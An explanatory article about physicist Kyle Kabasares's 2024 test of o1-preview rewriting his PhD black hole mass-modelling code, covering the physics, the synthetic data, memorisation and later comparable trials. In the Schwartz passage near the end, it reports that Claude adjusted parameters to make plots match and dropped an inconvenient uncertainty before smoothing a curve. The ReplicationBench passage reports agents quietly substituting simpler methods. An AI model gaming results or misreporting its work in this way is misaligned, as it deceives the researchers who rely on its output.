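# Kyle Kabasares's 2024 video of OpenAI o1-preview reproducing PhD code

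## The black hole code and the model that was asked to rewrite it

In September 2024 the physicist Kyle Kabasares gave OpenAI's new language model, o1-preview, the methods section of a paper from his PhD on black hole masses and asked it to write the kind of program the section describes. The original program had taken him most of a year. In about an hour, the model produced code that ran, and Kabasares recorded the session for YouTube. The significance of the comparison depends on what the program has to do and which parts are hard.

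Kabasares finished a physics PhD at the University of California, Irvine, in June 2023, then became a data scientist at the Bay Area Environmental Research Institute and NASA's Ames Research Center. The job is to apply machine learning to satellite data about the Earth, according to NASA's profile page *Kyle Kabasares*. The dissertation, *Black Holes and Revelations*, gives masses or estimates for eight black holes and describes a modelling framework Kabasares developed in Python. By 2025, Kabasares had written on YouTube about being "no longer an active researcher in the field".

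### Weighing a black hole with gas

Astronomers measure a black hole's mass from its pull on whatever orbits close to it. In some galaxies, a thin disc of cold gas circles the centre, and the carbon monoxide in that gas emits radio waves at a precisely known frequency. The observed frequency is higher when the gas moves toward Earth and lower when it moves away. The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of radio dishes in Chile that work as one telescope, records the emission as a data cube, a stack of images of the same patch of sky in which each image shows a slightly different frequency and so a different gas velocity. In gas-dynamical modelling, astronomers simulate such a disc and find the black hole mass at which the simulation best matches the cube.

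*Black Hole Mass Measurements of Early-Type Galaxies NGC 1380 and NGC 6861* (Kabasares, Barth and colleagues, 2022) reports black hole masses for two galaxies, 17 and 27 million parsecs away (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), and describes the program step by step. Kabasares adapted the program into Python from an older one in IDL, a scientific programming language, which Aaron Barth, Benjamin Boizelle and others had used on the galaxies NGC 1332 and NGC 3258.

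The physics begins with the speed of a circular orbit,

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{GM}{r}}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass inside the orbit and $r$ the orbit's radius. Take a black hole of one billion solar masses and gas 100 parsecs away from it, and ignore the stars. In units of parsecs, solar masses and kilometres per second, $G$ is about 0.0043, so $GM/r$ comes to 43,000 and the speed to about 207 km/s. A telescope picks up only the part of that motion that points toward or away from it. If the disc lies at 60 degrees to face-on, that part is at most 207 × sin 60°, or about 180 km/s.

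In a real galaxy the stars pull on the gas too, and so does the gas itself. The 2022 paper therefore uses a longer formula, which with its scaling constant set to one reads

$$v_c(r) = \left(\frac{GM_{\rm BH}}{r} + \Upsilon\, v_\star^2(r) + v_{\rm gas}^2(r)\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $v_\star$ is the speed that the stars alone would cause if their mass in solar units equalled their light in solar units. The mass-to-light ratio, $\Upsilon$, adjusts for their actual mass. The last term accounts for the disc's own gravity. Dark matter is left out because the stars far outweigh it so close to the centre.

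Most of the gas's motion comes from the gravity of the stars, and the fit has to separate out the black hole's share. At 100 parsecs, a black hole of the mass reported for NGC 1380 would by itself move gas at only about 80 km/s, while the gas in that disc reaches about 300 km/s. To get $v_\star$, the team described the galaxy's light in infrared Hubble Space Telescope images as a sum of about thirteen Gaussian curves, then converted that flat picture into a three-dimensional distribution of stars.

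Next the program tilts the disc. Barth, Sarzi and colleagues (2001), in *Evidence for a Supermassive Black Hole in the S0 Galaxy NGC 3245*, an earlier study that supplied the geometry, give the two relations it needs:

$$r^2 = \frac{x'^2}{\cos^2 i} + y'^2, \qquad v_{\rm los} = v_c\,\frac{y' \sin i}{r}$$

The angle $i$ is the disc's inclination, $y'$ is distance on the sky along the disc's long axis, and $x'$ is distance perpendicular to it. On the long axis $r$ equals $y'$, which gives the full sin $i$ of the worked example. On the short axis $y'$ is zero and the gas moves sideways, so it shows no shift.

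The program builds an artificial cube from these velocities. It splits each ALMA pixel into nine, since the speed of gas near the centre can vary considerably within one pixel, and gives each sub-pixel a bell-shaped spectral line centred on the computed velocity, with a width that represents turbulence. It sets the brightness of the lines from ALMA's map of the carbon monoxide. The telescope has already blurred that map, so the program first sharpens it with five rounds of the Richardson–Lucy algorithm, a standard deblurring procedure. Then it adds the sub-pixels back together and blurs every slice of the cube to ALMA's resolution.

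The blurring is the slowest step, but it is essential. In NGC 1380, the black hole outweighs the stars only within about 18 parsecs of the centre, or 0.22 arcseconds on the sky. ALMA's blur in that observation averaged 0.21 arcseconds, so the gas that carries the best information about the black hole lies within roughly one blur width of the centre.

Last comes the comparison. Kabasares, Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Gas-dynamical Mass Measurements of the Supermassive Black Holes in the Early-Type Galaxies*, write out the statistic:

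$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{d_i - m_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

For each point in the cube, $d_i$ is the observed brightness, $m_i$ the simulated brightness and $\sigma_i$ the noise. The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a search routine, adjusts at least nine parameters to minimise the sum: the black hole's mass, the mass-to-light ratio, the two coordinates of the disc's centre, its inclination, its orientation on the sky, the turbulence, the redshift and an overall brightness factor. Neighbouring ALMA pixels share noise, which makes a naive $\chi^2$ meaningless, so for NGC 1380 the team first averaged the data in blocks of seven by seven pixels, leaving 3,782 data points.

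The estimated mass of the black hole in NGC 1380 was 147 million solar masses, with an uncertainty of about 40 per cent and an expected range of 102 to 204 million. For NGC 6861, the estimate was only a range of one to three billion. That galaxy's gas disc has a hole in the middle, so no gas orbits where the black hole's gravity dominates. Two models of the starlight fitted the data almost equally well but led to masses of 1.13 and 2.89 billion.

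### Textbook steps and judgement calls

Much of this is undergraduate physics and ordinary numerical practice. Most physics graduates would be familiar with each of the individual parts: the orbital speed, the tilt, the bell-shaped lines, the blurring and the $\chi^2$ sum. Existing software handles several of the harder computations. GALFIT fits the starlight, JamPy turns the fit into rotation speeds, scikit-image sharpens, astropy blurs and LMFIT runs the search. The programmer has to combine these correctly, keeping every unit, axis and grid consistent, and a mistake there can produce a cube that looks plausible but is wrong.

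Other steps have no formula. The team picked out by eye the frequency channels that contained emission. It also used five rounds of sharpening, as Barth, Darling and colleagues (2016) did for NGC 1332. In *Toward Precision Black Hole Masses with ALMA*, they call that choice "somewhat arbitrary", explaining that five rounds sharpened the image enough and more began to amplify the noise.

Dust was the biggest problem. It hides starlight, and hidden starlight makes the stars seem lighter than they are, so the fit hands the missing mass to the black hole. Kabasares and colleagues tried a simple correction based on the galaxy's colour, found that it did not fully work, and ran the model with several assumed amounts of dust instead. They also had to choose how much of the disc to fit. The whole disc offers more data, but most of it lies where the stars dominate, and a slightly wrong stellar profile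 can then push the black hole to "an inaccurate, but highly precise value". They settled on the inner half. Their tests on NGC 1380 give an idea of what each choice is worth:

| Version of the NGC 1380 model | Black hole mass (millions of suns) |
|---|---|
| Published version: dust hides a quarter of the starlight behind the disc | 147 |
| Worst dusty pixels left out, no further correction | 185 |
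| Dust hides half of the starlight behind the disc | 127 |
| Dust hides three quarters of it | 102 |
| Innermost component of the starlight removed | 204 |
| Fit covers the whole disc | 163 |
| Fit covers only the inner third | 152 |
| Gravity of the gas left out | 143 |
| No splitting of pixels | 145 |
| Sixteen sub-pixels per pixel | 147 |

The bottom two rows are programming choices, and they hardly affect the mass. The rows about dust and starlight concern the program's inputs, and they change the mass by tens of per cent. Random noise has a much smaller effect than that, since the masses scattered by 1.4 per cent when the team added artificial noise to the best model 150 times and refitted it. The measurement needs a working program, but most of the doubt about the black hole's mass comes from decisions about a dusty galaxy that an astronomer has to make and defend.

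In their 2024 paper, Kabasares and colleagues applied the same method to two more galaxies, and the dust correction was again the largest source of error. For NGC 4786 they found a black hole mass of 500 million solar masses, with a statistical error of 20 million and a systematic error, the kind that comes from modelling choices, of 130 to 140 million. For NGC 5193 they found 140 million, with a statistical error of 3 million and a systematic error of 10 million downward and 150 million upward.

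### o1-preview at its release

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. It also released o1-mini, a smaller model that cost 80 per cent less and that the company recommended for coding. In *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024), OpenAI described the series as models that spend more time thinking before they respond. They do this by writing out a long "chain of thought" before the answer. OpenAI trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each question.

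Users could not read o1-preview's raw reasoning. ChatGPT showed them a summary that the model generated, and OpenAI gave several reasons for this decision, including competitive advantage. Anyone checking a program from o1-preview had the program, the accompanying explanation and that summary to work from.

When OpenAI released o1-preview, its comparisons with PhDs were about o1, not the preview. It said the next update, then still in development, performed similarly to PhD students on hard tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. It had also recruited people with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 outscored them. OpenAI cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in every respect.

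OpenAI's published scores for o1-preview were well above those of GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, but below o1's. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview answered 73.3 per cent of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 50.6 for GPT-4o and 77.3 for o1. Physics was by far its best subject, at 89.4 per cent; it scored 59.9 in chemistry. In simulated programming contests it reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o and the 89th for o1. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists only 50 per cent on GPQA Diamond on its *o1-preview* page, about level with GPT-4o's 49.

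It is hard to predict from any of these scores how well o1-preview would reproduce the black hole program. A GPQA question has a short, known answer, and a contest problem comes with an exact specification and automatic tests. For the black hole program, the model had to work from a methods section, which was written for other astronomers and leaves out a good deal.

The model also lacked features that ChatGPT users were used to. At release, o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files or images, so a user could paste in the text of a paper but could not upload an ALMA data cube. OpenAI limited users to 30 messages a week at launch and raised the limit to 50 on 17 September.

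By December 2026, many models had surpassed o1-preview. It scores 134 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, while the best model scores 173. It ranks 151st of 247 models, tied with four others; at its release it ranked second of 71. Epoch AI counts o1-preview and o1-mini as the first reasoning models, and finds that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without such reasoning. OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page for developers now marks the September 2024 version as deprecated.

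Epoch AI also lists each model's "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. The time horizon was nine minutes for GPT-4o and twenty minutes for o1-preview. For the best model, it is now 17 hours and 25 minutes.

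## What went into the session and what came out

Astana Hub, a technology park in Kazakhstan, reported in a short post that the session took six prompts and about 60 minutes, and that Kabasares had spent about ten months on the original program. The post attributes the story to remarks Kabasares made to reporters and does not list the prompts.

AI/ML API, a company that sells access to AI models, gives a second account in its blog post *GPT o1*. The post describes "Alex", an astrophysics PhD student who gave o1-preview the methods section of a paper and got in one hour what had taken ten months by hand. Alex is almost certainly Kabasares, although Kabasares had finished the PhD more than a year earlier. The post is promotional and deserves less trust than Astana Hub's account, but it describes what the model received, which Astana Hub's account leaves out.

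The session took place on or after 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. In a 2025 post, Kabasares marked a year since making two videos that had changed the direction of his channel, which fits a date soon after the release. He described the tests in the same post as "silly little experiments with AI".

### The text Kabasares pasted in

According to AI/ML API's post, the model saw the methods section and none of the original code. The post, which calls its subject Alex, quotes him as saying, "I did not even have to give it any example code". If those are Kabasares's words, o1-preview had to work out the program from prose and equations. That is the most likely reading of the session, but it relies on an advertisement that changed its subject's name.

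The methods section probably came from the 2022 paper on NGC 1380 and NGC 6861, which describes the program step by step. The 2024 paper's methods section would have required much the same code.

How much of the paper Kabasares pasted matters more. In the 2022 paper, the dynamical model has its own section, which comes after those on the telescope observations and the model of the galaxy's starlight. If he copied only the modelling section, o1-preview would have had the rules for the rotating disc, but the starlight model and the ALMA cube would have appeared in the text as inputs the program already had.

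Kabasares could not upload the data cube to o1-preview, and it was far too large to paste in as text. The program needed data to run on, so he asked the model to create some.

### Six prompts and no way to run the code

At launch the o1 models could not run code (prog.world, *Why OpenAI's New GPT Isn't Hype*). Thompson (2024), a fact sheet on the model, also lists ChatGPT's data-analysis tool as missing. Because o1-preview could not test the programs it wrote, Kabasares had to copy each version out of the chat, run it elsewhere and tell the model what had happened.

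AI/ML API credits the model with "real-time corrections". The model could revise a draft while it reasoned, before it showed an answer. But it could respond to a program crash only if the user reported it, so any correction that followed an error also depended on the user.

It is unclear what each of the six prompts asked for. At least one must have asked for the program, and that prompt or a later one must have asked for the artificial data. Some of the others presumably dealt with errors. Six prompts in 60 minutes is an average of one every ten minutes, including the model's thinking time and the time spent copying, running and reading.

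It is also unclear whether Kabasares switched to o1-mini along the way. Astana Hub calls the model "ChatGPT o1", and AI/ML API's story mentions only o1-preview. The podcast Humanity Unchained, which interviewed Kabasares, refers to a viral experience with "AI models", but the plural could cover several experiments. A switch would have made sense for a coding task, and from 17 September OpenAI allowed 50 queries a day with o1-mini, seven times the o1-preview limit.

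Passing errors back to a model works well for mistakes that stop the program. If a program tries to add two grids of different sizes, Python stops and reports the line, and a language model can usually fix the mistake from that message, but a mistake in the physics may not produce one.

Running the code does not reveal some mistakes, such as forgetting to convert an angle from degrees to radians. In both galaxies of the 2022 paper, the disc is tilted by about 75 degrees, and the program multiplies the gas's speed by the sine of that angle, 0.97. Python's sine function takes angles in radians, so without the conversion it returns the sine of 75 radians, which is −0.39. The program would still run and draw a rotating disc with one side approaching and the other receding, but the disc would turn the wrong way at well under half the right speed. Someone looking at the picture without a reference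 could easily miss the error. Nothing suggests that o1-preview made this mistake.

### What the synthetic data replaced

The program ran on synthetic data that Kabasares had asked o1-preview to create, whereas the original works on real observations. Astana Hub reports that he attributed the model's speed to the synthetic data. He also said proper use would need more inputs and processing in other software, and the generated code could serve only as a basis for further work.

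A programmer can make an artificial galaxy quickly by picking a black hole mass, a smooth curve for the starlight and a gas disc that fades outward, then computing the velocities, blurring the result and adding random noise. Because the programmer chose the galaxy's properties, they are all known exactly.

Real data take much longer to prepare. ALMA's dishes work in pairs, and software turns their combined signals into images. For NGC 1380, Kabasares and colleagues had two 23-minute observations, from June and September 2015. The processing used CASA, a software package for radio astronomy, and included subtracting the steady radio glow present at all frequencies, which leaves the carbon monoxide line.

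ALMA had recorded the line in channels 0.64 km/s wide. The team then made the cube's channels 10 km/s wide, to isolate narrow features in the gas near the centre. They set the pixels at 0.03 arcseconds, so that the telescope's blur covered six pixels in its narrowest direction. Another program, 3DBarolo, marked the pixels that contained emission, and the team added up the channels to map the gas.

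The team processed the starlight separately, starting from four Hubble exposures of NGC 1380, each 299 seconds long. They calibrated the exposures with calwf3, then used AstroDrizzle to combine them into one image and remove the distortion. They used MgeFit to measure how the brightness fell off from the centre. They also needed Hubble images at a shorter infrared wavelength to see where dust had reddened the light. The near sides of the two discs were 0.2 to 0.3 magnitudes redder than the far sides. Because the dust lies inside the galaxy, with stars both in front of it and behind it, the team could not correct for it as if it were a screen in front of all the stars.

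Even the small term for the gas's own gravity depends on outside information. To convert the carbon monoxide's brightness into a mass, the team assumed a ratio of 0.7 between two of its spectral lines and got 84 million solar masses for NGC 1380. Another group's measurement implied a ratio of 1.08, which is too high to be physical if both lines come from the same gas. Kabasares and colleagues judged about 0.9 more appropriate and tested its effect on the model. The higher ratio lowers the gas mass to about 65 million solar masses.

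Kabasares's caveat about synthetic data concerns these inputs and this outside processing, which come before the modelling program starts and which o1-preview's code replaced with invented numbers. The caveat also affects the last step, where the original program compares its simulated cube with ALMA's. The comparison is much easier if the "observed" cube also comes from a formula, because the noise can be independent from pixel to pixel, unlike in ALMA's images, and there is no dust to correct for unless someone adds it.

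An invented disc can also have gas exactly where the astronomer would like it. The 2022 paper gives a rough formula for the region in which a black hole's gravity dominates,

$$r_g \approx \frac{GM_{\rm BH}}{\sigma_\star^2}$$

where $\sigma_\star$ measures the spread of the stars' speeds. For NGC 6861 that spread is 389 km/s. With a black hole of two billion solar masses, the radius comes to about 57 parsecs. The hole in that galaxy's gas has a radius of about one arcsecond, or 130 parsecs, so the gas starts at more than twice the distance at which it would be most useful. A simple synthetic disc is brightest in the middle and has no such problem.

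Kabasares's description of the code as a basis for further work applies to the program itself. To use it on NGC 1380, someone would have to replace the invented arrays with files from the other packages and match their pixel sizes, channel widths and units. The blur would also have to match ALMA's for that observation, which was an ellipse of 0.24 by 0.18 arcseconds at a particular angle on the sky, whereas a quick test might use a circle. They would then have to choose which pixels to fit and how to treat the shared noise.

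### What "working" meant

AI/ML API quotes Alex's reaction, which begins, "Oh my God—it ran!" As this suggests, "working" in this session meant that the program finished without crashing and its output looked plausible to someone who knew what it should look like. That judgement has some value, but a glance at the output is a weak test of a numerical program.

Neither AI/ML API nor Astana Hub reports a black hole mass from the session or says how much of the original program's work the new one did. The original simulates the gas disc that a given black hole mass would produce, then fits the simulated disc to an observed one. A program that did only the simulation could still produce a convincing picture of rotating gas, but it wouldn't measure the black hole's mass.

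If o1-preview's code included the fit, synthetic data would have allowed a stricter test. The programmer gives the artificial galaxy a black hole of, for example, 200 million solar masses, then runs the fitting routine without giving it that number and checks whether the fit recovers it. If it doesn't, the program is broken. Astronomers routinely use tests of this kind.

A pass is less conclusive when the same code makes the data and fits them. Suppose the program has the mistake with radians described above. The artificial galaxy then rotates too slowly by a factor of 2.5, the model that the program fits to it rotates too slowly by the same factor, and the fit returns 200 million as it should. On real data the error would no longer cancel. With the tilt held at 75 degrees, the program would need orbital speeds 2.5 times too high to match the telescope. Mass goes as the square of speed, so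 the black hole would come out about six times too heavy. (The wrong direction of rotation would not give the mistake away, since the fit could absorb it by turning the disc through 180 degrees.)

A program is much less likely to recover a published mass by accident. For NGC 1380, the new program would have to run on the real cube with the same starlight model as the original and get close to 147 million solar masses. For NGC 6861, another team had already used the motions of stars, before the 2022 paper, to measure a mass of 2.0 billion solar masses, plus or minus 0.2 billion. That value falls within the gas model's range of one to three billion, which gives the original program some independent support. o1-preview's version could have gained this support only by running on the same data.

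Astana Hub reports only one comparison with the original, the time each program took to write. Kabasares could have compared the programs themselves without telescope data by giving both the same invented galaxy, with the same black hole mass and tilt, and subtracting one simulated cube from the other. If both programs were correct, the difference would be almost zero, and a mistake with the tilt would show up immediately. Neither account mentions such a test.

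## What the hour-against-a-year comparison measures

Kabasares's ten months and o1-preview's hour were both spent writing a program, but Kabasares had more to work out. As a graduate student, he had to learn how the measurement works, understand other people's IDL code, rewrite it in Python and get it to run on telescope data. o1-preview started from a description that he and his colleagues wrote after solving those problems.

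Someone reading a methods section learns what the researchers decided without spending the time it took them to decide. For example, a reader learns in a few sentences why Kabasares and colleagues blurred the simulated cube after adding its sub-pixels together. Blurring it on the fine grid of sub-pixels would be ideal but very slow, and two earlier teams had found that blurring afterward hardly changes the result.

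Anyone who works from the finished paper can skip the further work of modelling the noise and testing other assumptions about the gas. Earlier versions of the program treated the noise as uniform across each slice of the cube, but ALMA is less sensitive away from the centre of its view, and correcting the image for that makes the noise grow toward the edges. Kabasares and colleagues built a noise estimate that varies with position and frequency. They also tested whether gas might be spiralling inward and whether turbulence might vary across the disc. Each test meant changing the program and fitting it again, and the black hole mass stayed at 147 million solar masses both times.

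Kabasares had an advantage too, because he had a working IDL program to adapt, whereas o1-preview apparently saw no code. A fairer comparison would time an astronomer who knows Python but has never seen the program, working from the same pages as o1-preview and with the same freedom to invent the data. Nobody appears to have done this, but the astronomer would probably need more than an hour and much less than ten months.

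### From a faster step to a faster project

Even if o1-preview had replaced all of Kabasares's programming, the research would not have gone a thousand times faster. Suppose a model removes a fraction $f$ of the work in a project. The rest still takes as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by at most

$$S_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If the model removes 20 per cent of the work, the project goes at most 1.25 times as fast, and if it removes 50 per cent, at most twice as fast. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual share for Kabasares's project.

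The model's own speed matters surprisingly little. If it does its share $k$ times faster than a person, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Ten months of full-time work is about 1,600 hours, so a one-hour session gives a $k$ of 1,600. If $f$ is one half, the project becomes 1.999 times as fast. If the session had taken a full eight-hour day, $k$ would have been 200 and the speed-up 1.99.

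If a PhD takes five years and the program took ten months of that, removing those ten months entirely would shorten the PhD to four years and two months, a speed-up of 1.2. Even that overestimates the gain, because o1-preview did not prepare the ALMA data or model the starlight, and someone would have to check its code.

The formula assumes that the project stays the same. If programs become quick to write, an astronomer might try three rival models of a galaxy instead of one, or take on a measurement that was never worth a year of programming. The formula leaves out this additional research, which could be worth more than the time saved.

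### Memory as an explanation

o1-preview may also have seen the paper, its code or close relatives of them during training. The 2022 paper appeared in *The Astrophysical Journal* that August. A participant's note in Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*, puts the end of the model's training data at October 2023, fourteen months later. So the model could have seen the paper. If Kabasares pasted in the methods section of the 2024 paper instead, that version came out after the cutoff, but it describes essentially the same method.

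The code may have been available as well. Kabasares's GitHub profile, kylekaba, lists a public repository called "alma_dynamicalmodeling", which contains Python programs for modelling gas discs. It is unclear whether he made it public before October 2023, or whether he later addressed the question of training data.

Other programs of this type were certainly public. The Astrophysics Source Code Library's entry for *KinMS* (2020) describes an IDL and Python package that simulates telescope observations of cold gas. Astronomers have used it to measure black hole masses from carbon monoxide. A model trained on KinMS would have had a good template for most of what the methods section describes, even if its training data included none of Kabasares's code.

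Several tests could show whether o1-preview remembered the code or worked it out from the paper's methods section. The simplest is to compare its program with the repository, looking for shared function names, comments or quirks that the paper does not mention. Kabasares knew his own code well and would probably have noticed a near copy. Another test is to change the method in the pasted text. The 2022 paper splits each pixel into nine, so the prompt could ask for 25 and add an unusual rule for the turbulence. A model that works from the text will follow the changes, while one that relies on memory will tend to reproduce the published version. A third test is to give the model only the paper's title and see how much of the program it still produces.

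Unpublished work would be an even better test. One participant in Pruet and colleagues' study asked o1-preview to reproduce thesis results that it could not have seen, in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system stable. The model failed to reproduce them. Its answers showed knowledge of the field's standard techniques but contained critical errors about whether the system would stay stable, and it kept defending wrong solutions. This is only one case, and the model had to find a derivation, whereas in Kabasares's test it had a method to follow. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that o1-preview could have reproduced any given thesis in an hour.

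If the model relied heavily on similar programs, the session is weaker evidence that it could implement a method nobody has programmed before. Familiarity with the field would not make its program less useful, and Kabasares also learned from earlier code.

### Testing the program against a known mass

Whatever the origin of o1-preview's program, someone could test it on artificial galaxies of known black hole mass, generated by separate code. One success would not be enough, because a program can work in one part of its range and fail in another. *RotCurves* (2026), which presents a Python package for fitting the rotation of distant galaxies, reports that the package recovers its inputs very well when the signal is at least 25 times the noise, and less well as the signal weakens. It also finds systematic errors for low-mass discs. Tests of o1-preview's program would therefore need to cover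 a variety of masses, tilts and noise levels.

The search should also start from a poor guess. Kabasares and colleagues started every fit in their 150 noise tests from the best values. That was a sensible way to measure the effect of noise, but it does not show whether a new program can find the answer from a poor guess.

After that would come ALMA's real cube of NGC 1380. The 40 per cent uncertainty in the published mass would be far too loose a standard here. Two programs that use the same starlight model make the same assumption about dust, and they are fitting the same noise, so they should agree much more closely than that. The scatter in the team's 150 refits gives a better idea of how closely:

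| Quantity in the NGC 1380 fit | Published value | Scatter from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Black hole mass (millions of suns) | 147 | 2 |
| Mass-to-light ratio | 1.42 | 0.003 |
| Inclination (degrees) | 76.9 | 0.04 |
| Orientation on the sky (degrees) | 187.2 | 0.04 |
| Turbulence (km/s) | 10.5 | 0.13 |
| Velocity of the whole galaxy (km/s) | 1,853.86 | 0.15 |
| Brightness factor | 0.99 | 0.003 |

A result of 180 million solar masses would be within the published range, but the program that returned it would almost certainly contain a mistake. The other rows help to find it. For example, a wrong inclination can partly compensate for a wrong mass, but the inclination would then differ from 76.9 degrees.

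NGC 6861 can serve as a further check. Its black hole has two published masses that disagree, one for each model of the starlight, and a correct copy of the code should reproduce both.

It is unknown how much time beyond the hour Kabasares would have needed to get a program that passed these tests.

### Other researchers who tried o1-preview

A rough version of the code after an hour is still valuable, even if it needs another month. Turning a dense methods section into running code is skilled and often tedious work, and scientists have to do it whenever they want to use a technique whose code they cannot get. Kabasares, who judged the result, had also written the original code, so he was unusually well placed to see what was missing.

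Pruet and colleagues' study supports this reply, with some reservations. Researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Michigan happened to be meeting when OpenAI released o1-preview. The next day, almost twenty of them each set out to use the model on a meaningful technical problem they chose. They had five and a half days, and most took three working days. They worked on 16 problems, in fields from fusion energy to power grids, and scored the model from one to five on novelty, productivity, solution quality, strength as a colleague and importance to their team.

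The participants rated the solution acceptable or better in 80 per cent of the projects and strong or better in 40 per cent. Most compared the model to a PhD or master's student, a few to an undergraduate and one to a postdoctoral researcher. They generally gave it modest scores for novelty. Nearly all said it made them significantly more productive, and many estimated that it made them at least twice as fast. These are the participants' own impressions, and the paper includes a warning that the study is not statistically rigorous.

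The individual projects are more informative about Kabasares's result than the averages are. The closest one translated old Fortran and C++ code to run on graphics processors. Within two to three minutes, o1-preview produced one program that ran 240 times faster than the original and gave the same answer. Kabasares's session seems to have lacked that direct check. The gain was smaller on a harder piece of code.

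In a project on the geometry of colour, the researcher estimated that two weeks of work took two days, including time spent on a sign error and a lot of guidance. In quantum computing, a day's algebra took about an hour, including checking. Those researchers concluded that the gain depends strongly on how quickly a person can check the output.

Some projects went badly. On turbulence forecasting, o1-preview kept returning to a numerical method that failed, and the researcher found it slower than its predecessor. In the fusion project, it gave an incorrect argument that a material emitting more X-rays would reduce unwanted early heating of the fuel. Such a material would increase that heating. The participant, who had some background in the field, warned that errors like this are easy to miss at a glance.

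The mathematician Terence Tao was somewhat less impressed. He compared working with o1 to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on 15 September. He found that o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution with plenty of hints, but that it did not come up with the key ideas on its own and made some serious mistakes. He still considered it an improvement on earlier models. Its failure to come up with key ideas would have mattered little in Kabasares's session, because the methods section already contained them.

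### Later models and stricter checks

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is close to a systematic version of Kabasares's test. It divides 20 published astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the original paper. AI agents received the paper's text with the relevant results removed, the data, and a place to run code for up to six hours. One task was to locate three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses. An answer counted only if every number in it fell within a tolerance set by the paper's authors.

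The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 22 per cent on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 87 per cent of the tasks but scored 18 per cent, so most of its finished answers were wrong. This is a good reason to be careful about counting code that runs as a success. Some agents gave up early. Others left out steps that required specialist knowledge or replaced the paper's method with a simpler one, and Ye and colleagues note that non-experts might not spot such errors.

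They also tested how much the models relied on memory by making them guess without running code. Scores fell to between 2 and 8 per cent, so remembered results probably explain only a small part of the performance. However, this tests memory for a paper's numbers, while the question in Kabasares's case is whether the model remembered code.

The agents worked without human help, which makes the benchmark harder than Kabasares's session in one important respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 39 per cent when Ye and colleagues counted only its best attempts, so an expert who can recognise a good attempt should get considerably better results from the same model. The scores are also from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

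The physicist Alex Lupsasca ran a quicker test in August 2025. He had recently found new symmetries in an equation that describes how a black hole responds to tides, and he gave the equation to GPT-5 Pro with little guidance. According to OpenAI, the model returned the same symmetries after about 18 minutes, whereas Lupsasca had spent months on them. He could check the answer against his own, which is a much stronger test than seeing a program run. But the Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that he had published his paper on the symmetries in June, so the question of overlap with published work arises here too, at least if the model could search the web.

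Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, chose a problem with no published answer. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions, at a point where the standard approximation breaks down. He limited himself to text prompts and did not edit any files. The project took two weeks, and he estimates that it would normally have taken a year.

The first draft was ready after three days and looked professional, but Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match. In a later plot, Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. The central formula was also wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to identify this error, which Claude then fixed after a single prompt.

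Schwartz compared the calculation with simulated collisions and had Claude run the field's standard consistency checks, each of which exposed errors. Claude did each check in about five minutes, where a student might have taken two weeks, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to do. He also had GPT and Gemini review the work and found cases where all three models had missed the same terms. The final paper contains a new theorem, and Schwartz takes full responsibility for its correctness. Schwartz's own two weeks include the checking, so they measure the time saved better than Kabasares's hour does.

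Chi-kwan Chan, an astrophysicist at the University of Arizona, uses OpenAI's coding agent Codex on a black hole problem that is still open. The plasma around many black holes is too thin to simulate accurately as a fluid, and following every electron and ion takes too much computing, so Chan looks for better approximations and algorithms. In OpenAI's *Creating new simulations of black holes with Codex*, he says that he would need ten days to devise ten new approximations and that Codex can produce them in minutes. He also says the new methods can make the calculations 1,000 times faster.

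Those are two different gains, one in the time needed to think of a method and the other in the time a computer needs to run it. The second could make new simulations possible, the benefit that the speed-up formula leaves out. OpenAI's article is promotional, though, and gives no figures for the accuracy of the new methods. The University of Arizona (2026) more cautiously describes "candidate algorithms" that could greatly speed up the calculations. Chan still implements and verifies each approximation himself, and the ten-days-to-minutes comparison does not include that time.

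## How the story spread and what Kabasares did next

The story was circulating within four days of o1-preview's release. AINews (2024), a newsletter that summarises online discussion of AI, opens its issue for 13 to 16 September with mixed opinions of o1. It lists "Astrophysics PhDs" among the people who liked the model, along with Terence Tao and the programmer George Hotz. It does not name any astrophysicists, and the plural may well refer to Kabasares alone.

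The AINews issue also links to a tweet telling @kimmonismus, an X account that posts about AI, to watch a video uploaded "5 mins ago" in which o1 "solved his dissertation problem". Someone then shared the tweet in an online chat group for Aider, an AI coding tool, and AINews collected it from there. The tweet does not name the video's owner either, but the description closely fits Kabasares's session. The video's exact title and number of views are unconfirmed.

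If the tweet was about Kabasares, it exaggerated the result within five minutes of the upload. The problem in his dissertation was to measure the masses of real black holes, whereas o1-preview had written a program that ran on an invented galaxy.

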